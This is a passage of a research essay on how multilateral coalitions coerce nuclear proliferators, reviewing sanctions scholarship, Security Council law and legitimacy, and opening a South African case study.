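# Multilateral coalitions against proliferators: legitimacy, pressure and the case of AI

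## What a coalition against a proliferator is, and why its legitimacy might matter

A proliferator is a state that seeks nuclear, chemical or biological weapons against the rules or wishes of others. Other states have responded to such programmes with export bans, offers of aid, economic sanctions and, occasionally, bombing. Much of this is coercion, which means threatening or harming a state to make it change its behaviour, and states often do it in groups. A coercion coalition is a group of states that jointly coerce and bargain with one target. The best-known example is the P5+1, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) plus Germany, which reached a nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015. Some proposals for stopping dangerous AI projects would copy this model.

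Pressure on proliferators often wins some concession. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, counts 21 attempts to compel 14 states with economic or military threats, and finds that the target made some nuclear concession in 15 of them. He counts any concession, including temporary ones, so the figure overstates how often pressure ended a programme. It also does not show whether it matters who applies the pressure. It might matter because of legitimacy, the belief among the target, its public or third states that those applying the pressure have a right to do so. Legal authority can support that belief but does not guarantee it.

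### From an inspection to the Security Council

Most of the legal authority in this field starts with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

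The IAEA's 1957 statute sets out what happens when a state breaks its safeguards agreement. As the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains, inspectors report the breach to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it reports the state to the agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The statute uses the word "shall" at every stage, so on paper the process is automatic.

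Governments sit on the IAEA Board and vote on its decisions. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre, counted only six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to that year. Politics also affects when the Board acts. It found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not report it to the UN Security Council until 9 September 2026, because the report required another resolution. On that resolution, 23 states voted in favour, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

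A referral puts a case before the Council but does not itself impose a penalty. The power to penalise comes from Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which *Averting Catastrophe* (Kittrie 2007) explains article by article. The Council must first determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then impose measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as trade embargoes and asset freezes, or authorise force under Article 42. Article 25 makes these decisions binding on every UN member, and Article 103 places them above members' other treaty obligations. A government under UN sanctions therefore cannot escape them by citing its NPT right to peaceful nuclear energy.

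The UN Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Security Council can decide what counts as one. In January 1992 its president declared on behalf of all members that the spread of weapons of mass destruction is such a threat. Kittrie concludes that the Council can punish a state for proliferation even if it has broken no treaty. India and Pakistan had never joined the NPT, yet the Council repeated the 1992 declaration after they tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

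Politics limits the Council far more than law does. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it. Between 1945 and the end of the Cold War, by Kittrie's account, the Council imposed mandatory economic sanctions on only two targets, Rhodesia and South Africa. Over the next seventeen years it passed more than seventy sanctions resolutions concerning at least fifteen states. The Charter had not changed, but Washington and Moscow had begun to vote together.

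On 17 September 2026, eight days after the IAEA referral, Russia and China vetoed an American draft in the Security Council that would have extended the mandate of the Panel of Experts on Iran, the independent specialists who report to the Council on breaches of its sanctions. The draft received 11 votes, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia argued that the Council's authority over the Iranian nuclear file had lapsed in October 2025. Western governments hold that this authority had already been restored by snapback, a procedure for bringing back the old sanctions without a new vote to impose them. Russia also rejected the legality of the Council's October meeting on the referral, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. A veto can therefore both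 stop a measure and leave the world's main legal authority visibly split, which lets a target cite whichever side suits it.

### Who applies the pressure

Kittrie distinguishes sanctions imposed by the Security Council, by a regional body such as the European Union, by an ad hoc group of states and by a single state. A UN-authorised coalition binds even states that never wanted to take part, including the target's neighbours, whose controls at ports and borders determine whether an embargo works. The Council has no customs officers of its own and relies on states to enforce its sanctions. Kittrie therefore argues that the main outside check on its power to impose sanctions is its need for states to believe it is legitimate.

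An ad hoc coalition binds only those who choose to join, even when its members can point to a treaty breach or an IAEA finding. Such coalitions often overlap with ones backed by a Security Council resolution, because some countries' domestic law makes sanctions difficult without a resolution and easy once one exists. A mild resolution can therefore make a much harsher ad hoc effort possible.

A state acting alone can also assemble what looks like a coalition. The United States can do this through secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign firms or banks that deal with the target and so make them choose between the target's market and the dollar system. Most choose the dollar, and the target's trade may then shrink as much as under a UN embargo, even though foreign governments have not agreed to the sanctions and may object loudly. Because those governments share no bargaining position, they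 can offer the target little in return for compliance. Such cases are a useful test of whether legitimacy adds anything to economic weight, because they have a coalition's economic reach without the consent of other governments.

The reception of two attacks on Iraq suggests that a coalition's legitimacy might matter. Paul (1996), in *Strengthening the Non-Proliferation Regime*, notes that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osiraq reactor, which Israel defended as anticipatory self-defence, met near-universal condemnation. Ten years later a coalition bombed Iraq's nuclear facilities during the Gulf War, and other states approved or kept silent. The comparison is only suggestive, since Iraq had invaded Kuwait by 1991, and Paul considers that combination of circumstances unlikely to recur. It also covers only the reactions of third states, and Saddam Hussein may have seen little difference between the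 two attacks.

Even a UN mandate does not convince everyone that a coalition is legitimate. Paul thinks it would give sanctions international legitimacy and make it harder for neighbours to aid the target. But he warns that acting against a few weak states while the five nuclear powers and others keep their arsenals would amount to a new "atomic colonialism".

### Why breadth might calm a target, or corner it

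If a government wants a nuclear weapon because it fears a particular enemy, a demand to disarm from that enemy alone confirms the fear. Pauly observes that proliferators are especially reluctant to give up a source of security under threat from the states whose intentions alarmed them. When trading partners and old friends make the same demand, the government will find it harder to dismiss as the enemy's plot, and citizens who would have rallied against the enemy may be less sure whom to oppose.

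Coalition members friendly to the target might also give its leader a dignified way to comply. A leader who could not survive being seen to yield to Washington may be able to accept a proposal from Beijing or comply with the United Nations, and present either as a sovereign choice. Having several guarantors could also make an assurance, the promise that pressure will stop and not return if the target complies, more believable. If one member breaks the promise while the others keep trading, the target loses only part of what it bargained for.

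Work on Pakistan gives some support to that last idea. Davenport (2025) reviews the book *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, whose Pakistan chapter concludes that both the threat of sanctions and the offer to lift them were credible only when there was international consensus. But Pakistan went on to build the bomb, so the case is better evidence of the harm done by division than of what unity would have achieved. The insurance is also limited, because a member that defects may be able to use secondary sanctions to frighten off the others' companies, leaving the remaining guarantors willing to keep the promise but unable to do so.

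A coalition may also make a government less likely to give way. A government under pressure from one rival can still sell its oil elsewhere and ask another power for protection. If those other powers join the coalition, the government loses these options, along with evidence that anyone wants it to survive. It may then feel encircled, believing that hostile states surround it and no friendly power will help. Paul thought that North Korea, which had lost its Soviet and east European allies, had a siege mentality that sanctions in 1994 would have deepened, with unpredictable consequences for peace. The Security Council never imposed those sanctions, so his prediction was not tested, but it fits his broader finding that isolated states in long conflicts seldom give way.

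Coalitions can also have difficulty agreeing on when to lift sanctions. States join sanctions for different reasons, and Kittrie lists seven possible goals, among them changing the target's conduct, restricting its supplies, deterring others and satisfying voters at home. A concession that meets one member's goal may not meet another's, and the members then disagree over whether to lift the measures. Security Council sanctions without an end date stay in force until the Council votes to remove them, so any permanent member can keep them in place with the same veto that can protect a target from new sanctions.

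A broader coalition should often hurt its target more, because it leaves fewer places for sanctions busting, the trade by outsiders or disloyal members that replaces what sanctions cut off. But members also bargain measures down as a condition of joining. Kittrie complained that the sanctions the UN Security Council imposed on Iran in December 2006 and March 2007, after more than three years of delay, were among the weakest in its history. How much a coalition's breadth adds to the pressure has to be judged from the record of each case.

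### Losses, gambles and the assurance dilemma

Whether a cornered government gives in or lashes out depends partly on how people treat losses. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and take larger risks when they expect to lose. Most people prefer an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. A leader who expects sanctions to destroy the regime may in the same way prefer rushing to build a bomb, or going to war, to slow decline. Desperation here means a government's belief that waiting would be worse than a dangerous gamble. A government can also reach that belief through calculation, and findings about individuals' choices between sums of money apply only loosely to cabinets and dictators.

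Pauly's explanation, which does not rely on the psychology of loss, is that a threat works only if the target believes that complying will end it. A prisoner who expects a beating whatever he says has no reason to talk. Steps that make a threat more convincing also tend to make the promise of restraint less convincing, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. A country that masses troops on a border shows resolve, but it also looks as if it will invade whatever the target does. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro, similarly links the credibility of assurances to power and to a reputation for restraint.

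Pauly gives several reasons why a target might expect punishment after giving in, even from a coercer that intends to keep its promises. The coercer may have tied one set of sanctions to several demands, such as disarmament and human rights, so that meeting one demand brings no relief. The concession may reveal past cheating and provoke new demands. Or the coercer may lose control of its coalition.

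Some coalition members can punish a target even after it has made a deal. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of the British garrison at Fort William Henry and promised it safe passage. His Native allies, who had travelled hundreds of miles for plunder and felt cheated of it, attacked the retreating column. Pauly calls such members spoilers, because they want more from the target than the coalition's negotiator does. Members that want less are partners, who will go along with the deal and may reduce the harm to the target if another member breaks it.

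This distinction largely reconciles the two expectations about breadth. Adding a state strengthens the threat whatever its demands, but it should make a promise of relief more believable if those demands are smaller and less believable if they are larger. The number of members is therefore of little use without knowing what each of them wants. Coercers can reduce the risk that the target will doubt their promise by keeping spoilers out of the bargaining, attaching separate penalties to separate demands, or telling the target privately what the coercers already know.

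In Pauly's four detailed cases (South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran), targets tended to concede after assurances, rather than threats, became more credible. However, he finds that Iran curtailed its weapons work in 2003 because it feared an American attack, without any attempt to assure it. He treats this concession as partial, since the programme moved to more deniable activities. The exception suggests that a severe enough threat can sometimes produce a limited retreat without assurances.

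### Four questions for each case

The argument so far yields four questions to put to every coalition:

- Who joined, and why? A government that fears the weapon will behave differently from one that fears for its banks, especially once smuggling becomes profitable.
- What authority did the coalition claim, and who accepted it? The target may reject a Security Council mandate that its neighbours obey.
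- How did the target's leaders read the pressure? They might have seen a common rule, or one rival with many flags.
- What exit did the coalition offer? This covers the exact demands, the relief promised in return, and whose consent the relief required.

Comparing one country at different moments helps, because its geography, enemies and ruling elite change less than the pressure on it does. Even so, what leaders believe is by far the hardest question to answer, and their speeches are a poor guide. Murphy reported that after the September 2026 referral, Iran's mission to the IAEA called the resolution political, although 23 states had voted for it, and blamed the whole situation on American and Israeli aggression. A government might post that because it sincerely felt surrounded, or because it privately took the European votes seriously but wanted to keep its public united or bargain for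 a better deal.

Internal records are better evidence, because officials had less reason to perform for outsiders. Pauly draws on the archives of South Africa's apartheid government and on recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers, which American forces captured after the 2003 invasion. These records can still mislead, since advisers flatter dictators and people may choose their words knowing that a meeting is being recorded. Internal records are scarce for Libya. Nobody knows what became of the official archives after the 2011 civil war, and much of the story comes from the American and British officials who negotiated with Muammar Qaddafi. For Iran, Pauly relies on documents that Israeli intelligence stole in 2018, IAEA reports, and interviews with people eager to defend or attack the 2015 agreement. Claims about what Qaddafi or Iran's leaders believed therefore deserve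 less confidence than similar claims about South African or Iraqi leaders.

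## Studies comparing collective with single-state pressure

Because leaders' concessions are usually easier to document than their beliefs, political scientists have collected hundreds of sanctions episodes, scored how far each target gave way, and compared the targets of coalitions with those of single states. Most of the episodes concern coups, wars or human rights, so the results apply to proliferators only by analogy.

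Sanctions in general have a modest record. *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), a brief from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that conventional trade and financial sanctions bring some meaningful change about 40 per cent of the time, and most targeted ones, such as bans on luxury goods, about 20 per cent. The economists behind the Global Sanctions Database scored sanctions more generously, counting about half of all stated goals as at least partly achieved and 35 per cent as completely achieved (The New York Times, 2022). They warned that such scores involve judgement, so a ten-point gap between two studies may reflect only differences in scoring.

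### The early finding that acting alone works better

Most writers on sanctions once assumed that a state imposing them needs other states to join. A target can usually find other buyers and suppliers, and trade theory suggests that for ordinary goods a state can turn prices against the target only if it has more than half of the productive capacity, which few countries have.

Researchers who tested whether sanctions work better when states cooperate found no evidence that they do. Nearly all used data from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, who compiled sanctions cases from 1914 onwards and scored how far each sender achieved what it wanted. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, lists at least four studies in which the successful cases had the least cooperation among senders. He knew of none with a significant result in the other direction.

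Bad coding could have produced this result, so Drezner checked the cooperation scores against trade records. His sample has 110 observations from 1914 to 1990.

| Cooperation with the main sender | Cases | Share of target's trade with all senders | Cost to target, as share of GNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 18.0% | 1.03% |
| Minor | 24 | 20.3% | 1.94% |
| Modest | 15 | 38.2% | 2.08% |
| Significant | 10 | 56.2% | 3.59% |

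The broadest coalitions accounted for about three times as much of the target's trade as lone senders did, and their sanctions cost the target more than three times as much. Leaky embargoes therefore cannot fully explain why coalitions achieved so little. The evidence on broad coalitions is thin, since only ten cases involved significant cooperation, compared with 61 that involved none.

### Why a larger coalition might win less

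Kaempfer and Lowenberg (1999), in *Unilateral Versus Multilateral International Sanctions*, argue that a broad embargo can enrich a government's supporters while it impoverishes the opposition. If an embargo makes petrol scarce, whoever holds an import licence or controls a border crossing can sell petrol at several times the old price, and in a dictatorship that person is probably a friend of the regime. Economists call the extra profit a rent. The argument rests on a model in which policy follows the relative strength of interest groups, not on a count of cases. Kaempfer and Lowenberg add that sanctions from one country with close ties to the target often do work.

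Drezner tested three other explanations against the data. One was that coalitions form only over disputes in which neither side would ever yield. If so, cooperation should be associated with territorial disputes, hostile relations and long sanctions, but he found no significant link with any of them.

Alternatively, the agreement among coalition members may leave no room to compromise with the target. Governments recruit partners by appealing to a principle, which is hard to compromise on. Late in 1990 Iraq offered to leave all of Kuwait except two islands, and the coalition had to refuse because it had formed to defend Kuwait's sovereignty as a whole. If this were common, disputes over sovereignty should involve international organisations more often and last longer. The link with international organisations was weak, and the disputes did not last longer.

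Drezner's remaining explanation for why cooperation can weaken sanctions was desertion, in which members join, lose trade and then leave one by one. He calls this backsliding. He reasoned that an international organisation should reduce it, so he separated coalitions with such backing from ad hoc ones. His regressions held constant the costs to both sides, earlier relations between them and outside help for the target. More cooperation was associated with smaller concessions when the coalition had no organisation's support, a result significant at the 1 per cent level, and with larger concessions when it did. He concluded that a weak sender acting alone is more likely to succeed than an ad hoc coalition, and that a coalition with institutional backing is more likely to succeed than either.

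His published coefficients give a fairly clear reason not to build a coalition that will fall apart, and a weaker reason to expect a UN-backed coalition to do better than a determined single state. On the abstract scale of his regression for the size of concessions, moving from no cooperation to significant cooperation lowers the score by about 1.8 when the coalition is ad hoc. The extra economic pain that coalition causes offsets only about half a point of the drop. With an organisation's support, the same move raises the score by about 0.5, but that figure is a sum that includes an imprecise estimate, and only 24 cases had such support.

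The 1980 American grain embargo against the Soviet Union, imposed after the invasion of Afghanistan, went almost exactly as this theory predicts. Eight days after President Carter announced it, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised to limit their own sales. A few days later the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price. Argentina dropped out and in April signed a five-year contract. Australia and then Canada began to sell more. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo soon after taking office. The Hufbauer data list this as a case of fairly high cooperation because they record what states promised at the start.

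### Backsliding in numbers

A hypothetical example shows why the prospect of a member leaving can be enough to defeat a coalition. Suppose a weapons programme is worth 12 units to a government that looks four years ahead. Sanctions by the full coalition do 5 units of harm a year, falling to 2 once an important member leaves. The last row shows a single state imposing sanctions that do less harm but never lifting them.

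| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition lasts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Member leaves after year 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| One steady sender | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 14 |

A government that expects the coalition to last will concede, because it would lose 20 by holding out and only 12 by conceding. If it expects a member to leave, it will hold out, because its loss from the sanctions falls to 11. It would also concede to the steady single sender, even though that sender's sanctions never hurt it as much as the coalition's do in the first year.

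Real governments do not know in advance whether the coalition will hold, but they can wait a year and see. If the coalition is still whole after a year, the government gives up the programme, having lost 5 in sanctions and 12 in the programme, or 17 in all. If a member has left, the government carries on and loses 11. If the coalition holds with probability *p*, the government loses 11 + 6*p* on average by waiting and 12 by conceding at once, so waiting is better when *p* is below one in six.

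This threshold is low enough that only a very shaky coalition would fall below it, but it rises quickly with the value of the programme. If the programme is worth 14, waiting costs 11 + 8*p*, which is less than 14 as long as *p* is below three in eight. Governments that think a bomb essential to their survival should therefore be the most willing to try to wait out a coalition. Leaders who take larger risks to avoid a loss, as prospect theory predicts, would wait at even worse odds. The example also assumes that sanctions end when the target complies, and the assurance dilemma gives the target reason to doubt that.

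One episode suggests that targets do hold out because they expect a coalition to split. NATO bombed Serbia for more than ten weeks in 1999 and held together despite opposition within Greece and Italy. A senior Yugoslav official said afterwards that Belgrade would have given in sooner but had convinced itself that the alliance would split. This is one official's account after a defeat, but it is direct testimony about what the target expected.

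Drezner argues that international organisations can make members less likely to desert a sanctions coalition. They can channel money to the members that lose most, as they did for Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. Regular meetings let each government check that the others are still applying the sanctions. A mandate also makes sanctions easier for politicians to defend at home. In 1993 and 1994 Japan was reluctant to sanction North Korea without UN backing, partly because of embarrassing financial links between Japanese political parties and an association of Korean residents.

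In *Instrumental or Symbolic?*, Walentek models a state's decision to join sanctions. Each of two states gains *b* when the other sanctions the target and loses *c* when it does so itself. If both sanction, each gains *b* − *c*, but either could gain all of *b* by staying out while the other sanctions, so neither will take part if they meet only once. If they will meet again with probability *w*, and each can answer desertion with desertion, cooperation becomes worthwhile once *w* is at least *c*/*b*. If *b* is 5 and *c* is 2, for example, *w* must be at least 40 per cent. In a large set of sanctions cases, Walentek found that states were more likely to sanction together if they had spent years in the same international organisation or had a record of keeping to earlier sanctions. A coalition that has to form quickly among states without such a history would start at a disadvantage.

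### Newer data reverse the result

Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, repeated the comparison with the newer Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data, which cover 1971 to 2000 and include threats that senders never carried out. According to Walentek, they had 888 cases, about six times as many as in the older collection. This time multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones, particularly in security disputes. Walentek reports that a later update to 1,412 cases confirmed the result, although both kinds of sanctions still failed more often than they succeeded.

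Bapat and Morgan also tested three theories of why coalitions might do worse and found support for only one. According to that theory, the result depends on how many issues are at stake and whether an international institution is involved. When all members want the same single thing, each new member adds pressure. When they want several things, the target can detach one member by offering it what it cares about most. For example, if one state mainly wants inspectors admitted and another mainly wants an end to arms shipments, a target that admits inspectors may end the first state's opposition and keep its arms trade. An institution can prevent this by fixing the demands in advance. Walentek cautions that the data contain few coalitions with several demands, so a handful of coding errors could account for that part of the finding.

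The two collections disagree partly because they cover different periods. Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, has published counts from the Hufbauer data extended to 2014. Subtracting the cases in which the United States acted alone from all American cases gives the following comparison.

| American sanctions | 1914–1969 | 1970–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10 successes in 19 cases (53%) | 11 in 54 (20%) |
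| With others | 7 in 17 (41%) | 25 in 57 (44%) |

The advantage of acting alone also disappears from the older data when the cases after 1970 are counted separately. The success rate of American coalitions hardly changed, while the rate for the United States acting alone fell by more than half. One plausible reason is that targets had more alternatives to the United States as other economies grew. These are raw counts, and the kinds of dispute also changed between the periods, so they cannot prove that acting in a coalition made the difference. But they make it hard to treat the early finding as a general rule, and coalitions succeeded more often in the period that matters most for proliferation.

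### The cases that never enter the data

All of these comparisons share a weakness, because governments do not choose coalitions at random. Kaempfer and Lowenberg (2007), in *The Political Economy of Economic Sanctions*, point out that the processes that produce sanctions are linked to those that decide their outcome. Suppose governments face 100 easy disputes and 100 hard ones. They handle the easy ones alone and win 50. They build coalitions for the hard ones and win 30, where they would have won only 20 alone. The success rate would be 50 per cent for single states and 30 per cent for coalitions, even though coalitions won more of the hard disputes than single states would have.

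Drezner's own results contain a hint of this. The only factor clearly associated with cooperation was third-country help for the target, meaning that coalitions tended to form against targets with a patron. His main test accounted for such help, but only as present or absent, and a patron like the Soviet Union helps a target more than a friendly neighbour does.

Some senders may also care little whether the target gives in. Walentek cites a study by Taehee Whang of American presidents' approval ratings between 1948 and 1999, which found that imposing sanctions raised a president's support at home whatever they achieved abroad. Sanctions imposed for this reason count as failures in the data, though they may have done what the president wanted.

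Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions against nuclear programmes look ineffective because they work mostly by deterring governments from starting one. Rational leaders consider the likely sanctions first, so a believable threat stops states that depend on the United States for trade or protection, which have the most to lose. The threat became believable in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law and the United States began to carry it out regularly. Since then, by Miller's account, only insulated, inward-looking regimes, which sanctions hurt least, have gone ahead.

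Nicholas Miller supports his argument with a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American non-proliferation sanctions, and histories of South Korea and Taiwan, two dependent allies that began weapons work and stopped. According to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of his research, nearly a dozen states began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple did afterwards, a trend that fits his argument.

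In the same years, the United States and the Soviet Union were also working together to build up the NPT, so the decline may be due partly to cooperation between the two rivals as well as to American threats. The timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Miller's evidence also complicates the case for coalitions because the successful threats he describes came from one country. But that country protected the states it threatened, and losing its goodwill would have left them more exposed to their enemies. Kaempfer and Lowenberg likewise attribute successful unilateral sanctions to senders with close ties to the target, and in Drezner's data friendly targets conceded significantly more than hostile ones. A friendly state acting alone may therefore achieve more than a coalition, but the studies give no comparable reason to expect much from a rival acting alone. The United States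 was an ally of South Korea but has been an enemy of Iran since 1979, so its success with South Korea is little evidence of what it could achieve alone against Iran.

The deterrent may also be weakening. Miller (2019) worries about whether sanctions will remain usable against proliferators, and recommends that senders grant prompt and substantial relief once a target agrees to a bargain. He also suggests that they put the nuclear issue ahead of their other disputes, even if that means lifting some unrelated sanctions.

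### How much economic weight a coalition adds

Economists have instead estimated the economic loss a coalition causes its target, regardless of how the target responds. *Brothers in Arms* (Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, 2023) uses trade records from 2000 to 2019 to estimate how much the sanctions on Iran in 2012 and on Russia in 2014 raised the cost of trade in each sector. It then enters those increases into a model of the world economy with 141 countries or regions and 65 sectors, in which buyers turn to the cheapest supplier still available to them. The model estimates the resulting loss of welfare, which is roughly a country's real income.

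To judge how much pressure the coalitions had applied, the researchers reran the model with every country taking part, with a complete embargo, and with both.

| Modelled welfare loss | Actual coalition | Every country |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, actual measures | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Iran, complete embargo | 4.0% | 13.2% |
| Russia, actual measures | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Russia, complete embargo | 8.8% | 15.2% |

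The coalition against Iran imposed 39 per cent of the loss that the same measures would have caused if every country had taken part, and 47 per cent of the loss that its own members could have caused with a complete embargo. For the coalition against Russia, the figures were 58 and 16 per cent respectively. Iran's opponents were therefore missing important partners, while Russia's had most of the partners they needed but chose mild measures that largely spared Russian gas. Neither coalition came close to imposing the loss that complete isolation would have caused.

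Chowdhry and colleagues also report that acting together raised the loss by 20 per cent for Iran and 12 per cent for Russia. These figures measure how much more harm an average member does by joining last than by acting alone. Each new member adds more harm because earlier members have already closed the target's other markets. A coalition's total effect is much larger because it includes every member's contribution.

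Of the countries outside the coalition, China mattered most. If it had joined, Iran's welfare loss would have risen by about 75 per cent, to 3.3 per cent, and Russia's by about 22 per cent. China would have lost only about 0.03 per cent of its welfare in either case. The cheapest coalition that could have hurt Iran as much as the real one did would have had ten members. Seven were in the real coalition, and the newcomers included China and Russia.

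These results assume that a new member copies the existing sanctions in full, and that nobody leaves or weakens them in return. Real negotiations rarely go that way, as Kittrie's complaint about the first UN sanctions on Iran illustrates. A coalition that includes China but imposes weaker sanctions could hurt the target less than a coalition without China.

Joining can also become more expensive as others join. When many countries stop buying Iranian oil together, they compete for the remaining supply and push up its price. The average member's loss was therefore about 15 per cent higher than if it had acted alone, and Greece, South Korea, Turkey, Spain and Japan lost most. In the Russian case, where the sanctions did not cut off oil and gas, acting together lowered the average loss by 4.5 per cent. A broad oil embargo therefore increases the pressure on its target but also gives members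 more reason to backslide.

Coalition members could compensate one another, but estimates of the amount needed vary widely. For the Iran sanctions, Chowdhry and colleagues first estimated 2.9 billion dollars. The version later published in a journal lowered this to 591 million, according to Bartsch (2024) in *Economists reveal the costs of sanctions*. The coalition's share of Iran's possible loss was about 39 per cent in both versions, so the uncertainty is mainly about the amount of compensation.

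A larger economic loss does not guarantee a concession. Drezner found that targets made larger concessions when sanctions cost them more, so economic weight matters to some extent. But the trade model leaves out how governments decide, and a ruler who can pass the loss on to the population may be little affected.

### Why a Security Council vote might persuade

A coalition is supposed to add legitimacy as well as economic weight. Drezner concludes that cooperation adds no legitimacy, but his data do not measure whether anyone thought the sanctions legitimate. An international organisation's support may have helped by keeping members committed to the sanctions, as he believes, or by persuading the target's neighbours and public, and his regression cannot distinguish between these explanations.

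Political scientists disagree about why a vote by the fifteen members of the UN Security Council should persuade anyone. Alexander Thompson and Terrence Chapman argue that the vote conveys information. The Council includes states with opposed interests, some of which would gladly obstruct an American bid for power. If the United States seeks approval and those states don't block it, other governments can infer that its aims are probably limited. Ordinary people, who know little about the dispute, learn that well-informed outsiders find the policy acceptable. On this account, approval is more informative when it comes from sceptical states than from allies, and a predictable veto reveals little.

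Erik Voeten doubts that people look to the Security Council for expert or impartial judgement. He sees the Council as a bargain among powerful states about how far any of them, especially the United States, may go in using force. A state shows that it accepts the limit by obtaining the Council's approval. If it acts without approval, the other states have a shared signal that it has broken the bargain and can resist it together.

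The accounts predict different effects from a case like Russia and China's September 2026 veto of the panel monitoring the Iran sanctions. If votes matter because they convey information, the veto should change few minds, since everyone already knew the Russian and Chinese positions. It does more harm if votes matter because they set an agreed limit, since the members no longer agree on where that limit lies.

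Pressure backed by a widely supported principle can also harden the target's resistance. The sociologist Johan Galtung observed this in Rhodesia, whose white rulers responded to international sanctions by building an identity around defying them. Pressure can therefore gain legitimacy among third states while losing it in the eyes of the target.

### What survey experiments can test

Researchers can test parts of these theories on the public. They give randomly chosen groups different versions of a news story and then ask everyone the same question. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, any sizeable gap in the answers should come from the wording.

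Atsushi Tago and Maki Ikeda ran a survey experiment in Japan about support for American military action, varying what had happened at the UN Security Council. Council approval raised support, and an American attempt to win approval raised it somewhat even when the attempt failed. This fits the idea that publics want a great power to accept some restraint. Japan is an American ally whose help Washington often wants, so the finding is relevant to how easily a coalition can recruit and keep members.

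Timothy Frye ran survey experiments in Russia while the country was under the sanctions that followed the annexation of Crimea. He found little evidence that the sanctions rallied Russians around their leader, as many writers expect foreign pressure to do. This weakens one common argument against sanctions, though Russians may be guarded when answering questions about their government.

Neither study tests whether people in a target country respond differently to the same demand and costs when they come from a broad group of countries rather than a single enemy, which is the comparison that matters most for proliferators. The Japanese experiment concerned the use of force, and it varied the authority behind one country's action rather than the number of countries acting. Frye's respondents had experienced sanctions from the United States, the European Union and several of their partners.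 The Security Council could never have endorsed these sanctions, because Russia has a veto, so his results cannot show how Russians would have responded to a demand that China had voted for.

Even a perfect survey experiment of this kind would reveal little about leaders. They have intelligence reports and advisers, and often a personal stake in the weapon. Unlike leaders, someone reading about an imaginary embargo does not risk being overthrown or killed. Public opinion can still constrain a leader who fears elections or unrest, and it might make a concession easier to justify. But in this debate, encirclement and desperation are beliefs held by the people who decide, so a president can feel more surrounded than ever even if the population does not rally in support.

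## South Africa: an arms embargo on an isolated government, 1977–1993

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Its white-minority government made six bombs while much of the world was imposing sanctions on it, and destroyed them as apartheid, its system of racial rule, was ending. Its officials had to decide under real pressure, unlike people answering a survey.

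South Africa's nuclear programme began before most of the sanctions. According to Pauly's chapter, *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, South African scientists could enrich uranium on a laboratory scale by 1967. In 1969 the prime minister, John Vorster, set up a committee to study nuclear explosives for mining. In 1974 he turned that work towards a deterrent and approved a test site in the Kalahari Desert. South Africa had not signed the NPT, so none of this broke the treaty.

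The region then became more dangerous for South Africa. Angola and Mozambique won independence from Portugal in 1975, and that October South Africa intervened in Angola's civil war with secret American backing. Congress ended that support once it became public, and Cuba sent troops to fight on the other side. Also in 1975, the United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor and refused to refund what Pretoria had already paid. In June 1977 the IAEA Board of Governors voted to give South Africa's seat to Egypt, whose nuclear industry was less advanced. The resolution that prompted the vote cited apartheid.

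### The Kalahari test site

In July 1977 Soviet satellites photographed drilling equipment and boreholes in the Kalahari. The National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) recounts that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter in early August, asking for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear-weapon state. He also wrote to the British prime minister, James Callaghan. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* reports that the Americans seem to have had similar images but had not told London. A State Department cable to Tokyo (1977) shows that Moscow also approached France and West Germany.

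Moscow had more than one motive. Its news agency publicly accused NATO countries and Israel of helping Pretoria, shortly before an anti-apartheid conference opened in Lagos. Washington also had reasons to move fast. An American memorandum of 13 August, published by the National Security Archive, warned that the Soviet Union, worried allies and Third World countries were looking to the United States, and that if Washington waited, it might lose control of events in the Security Council.

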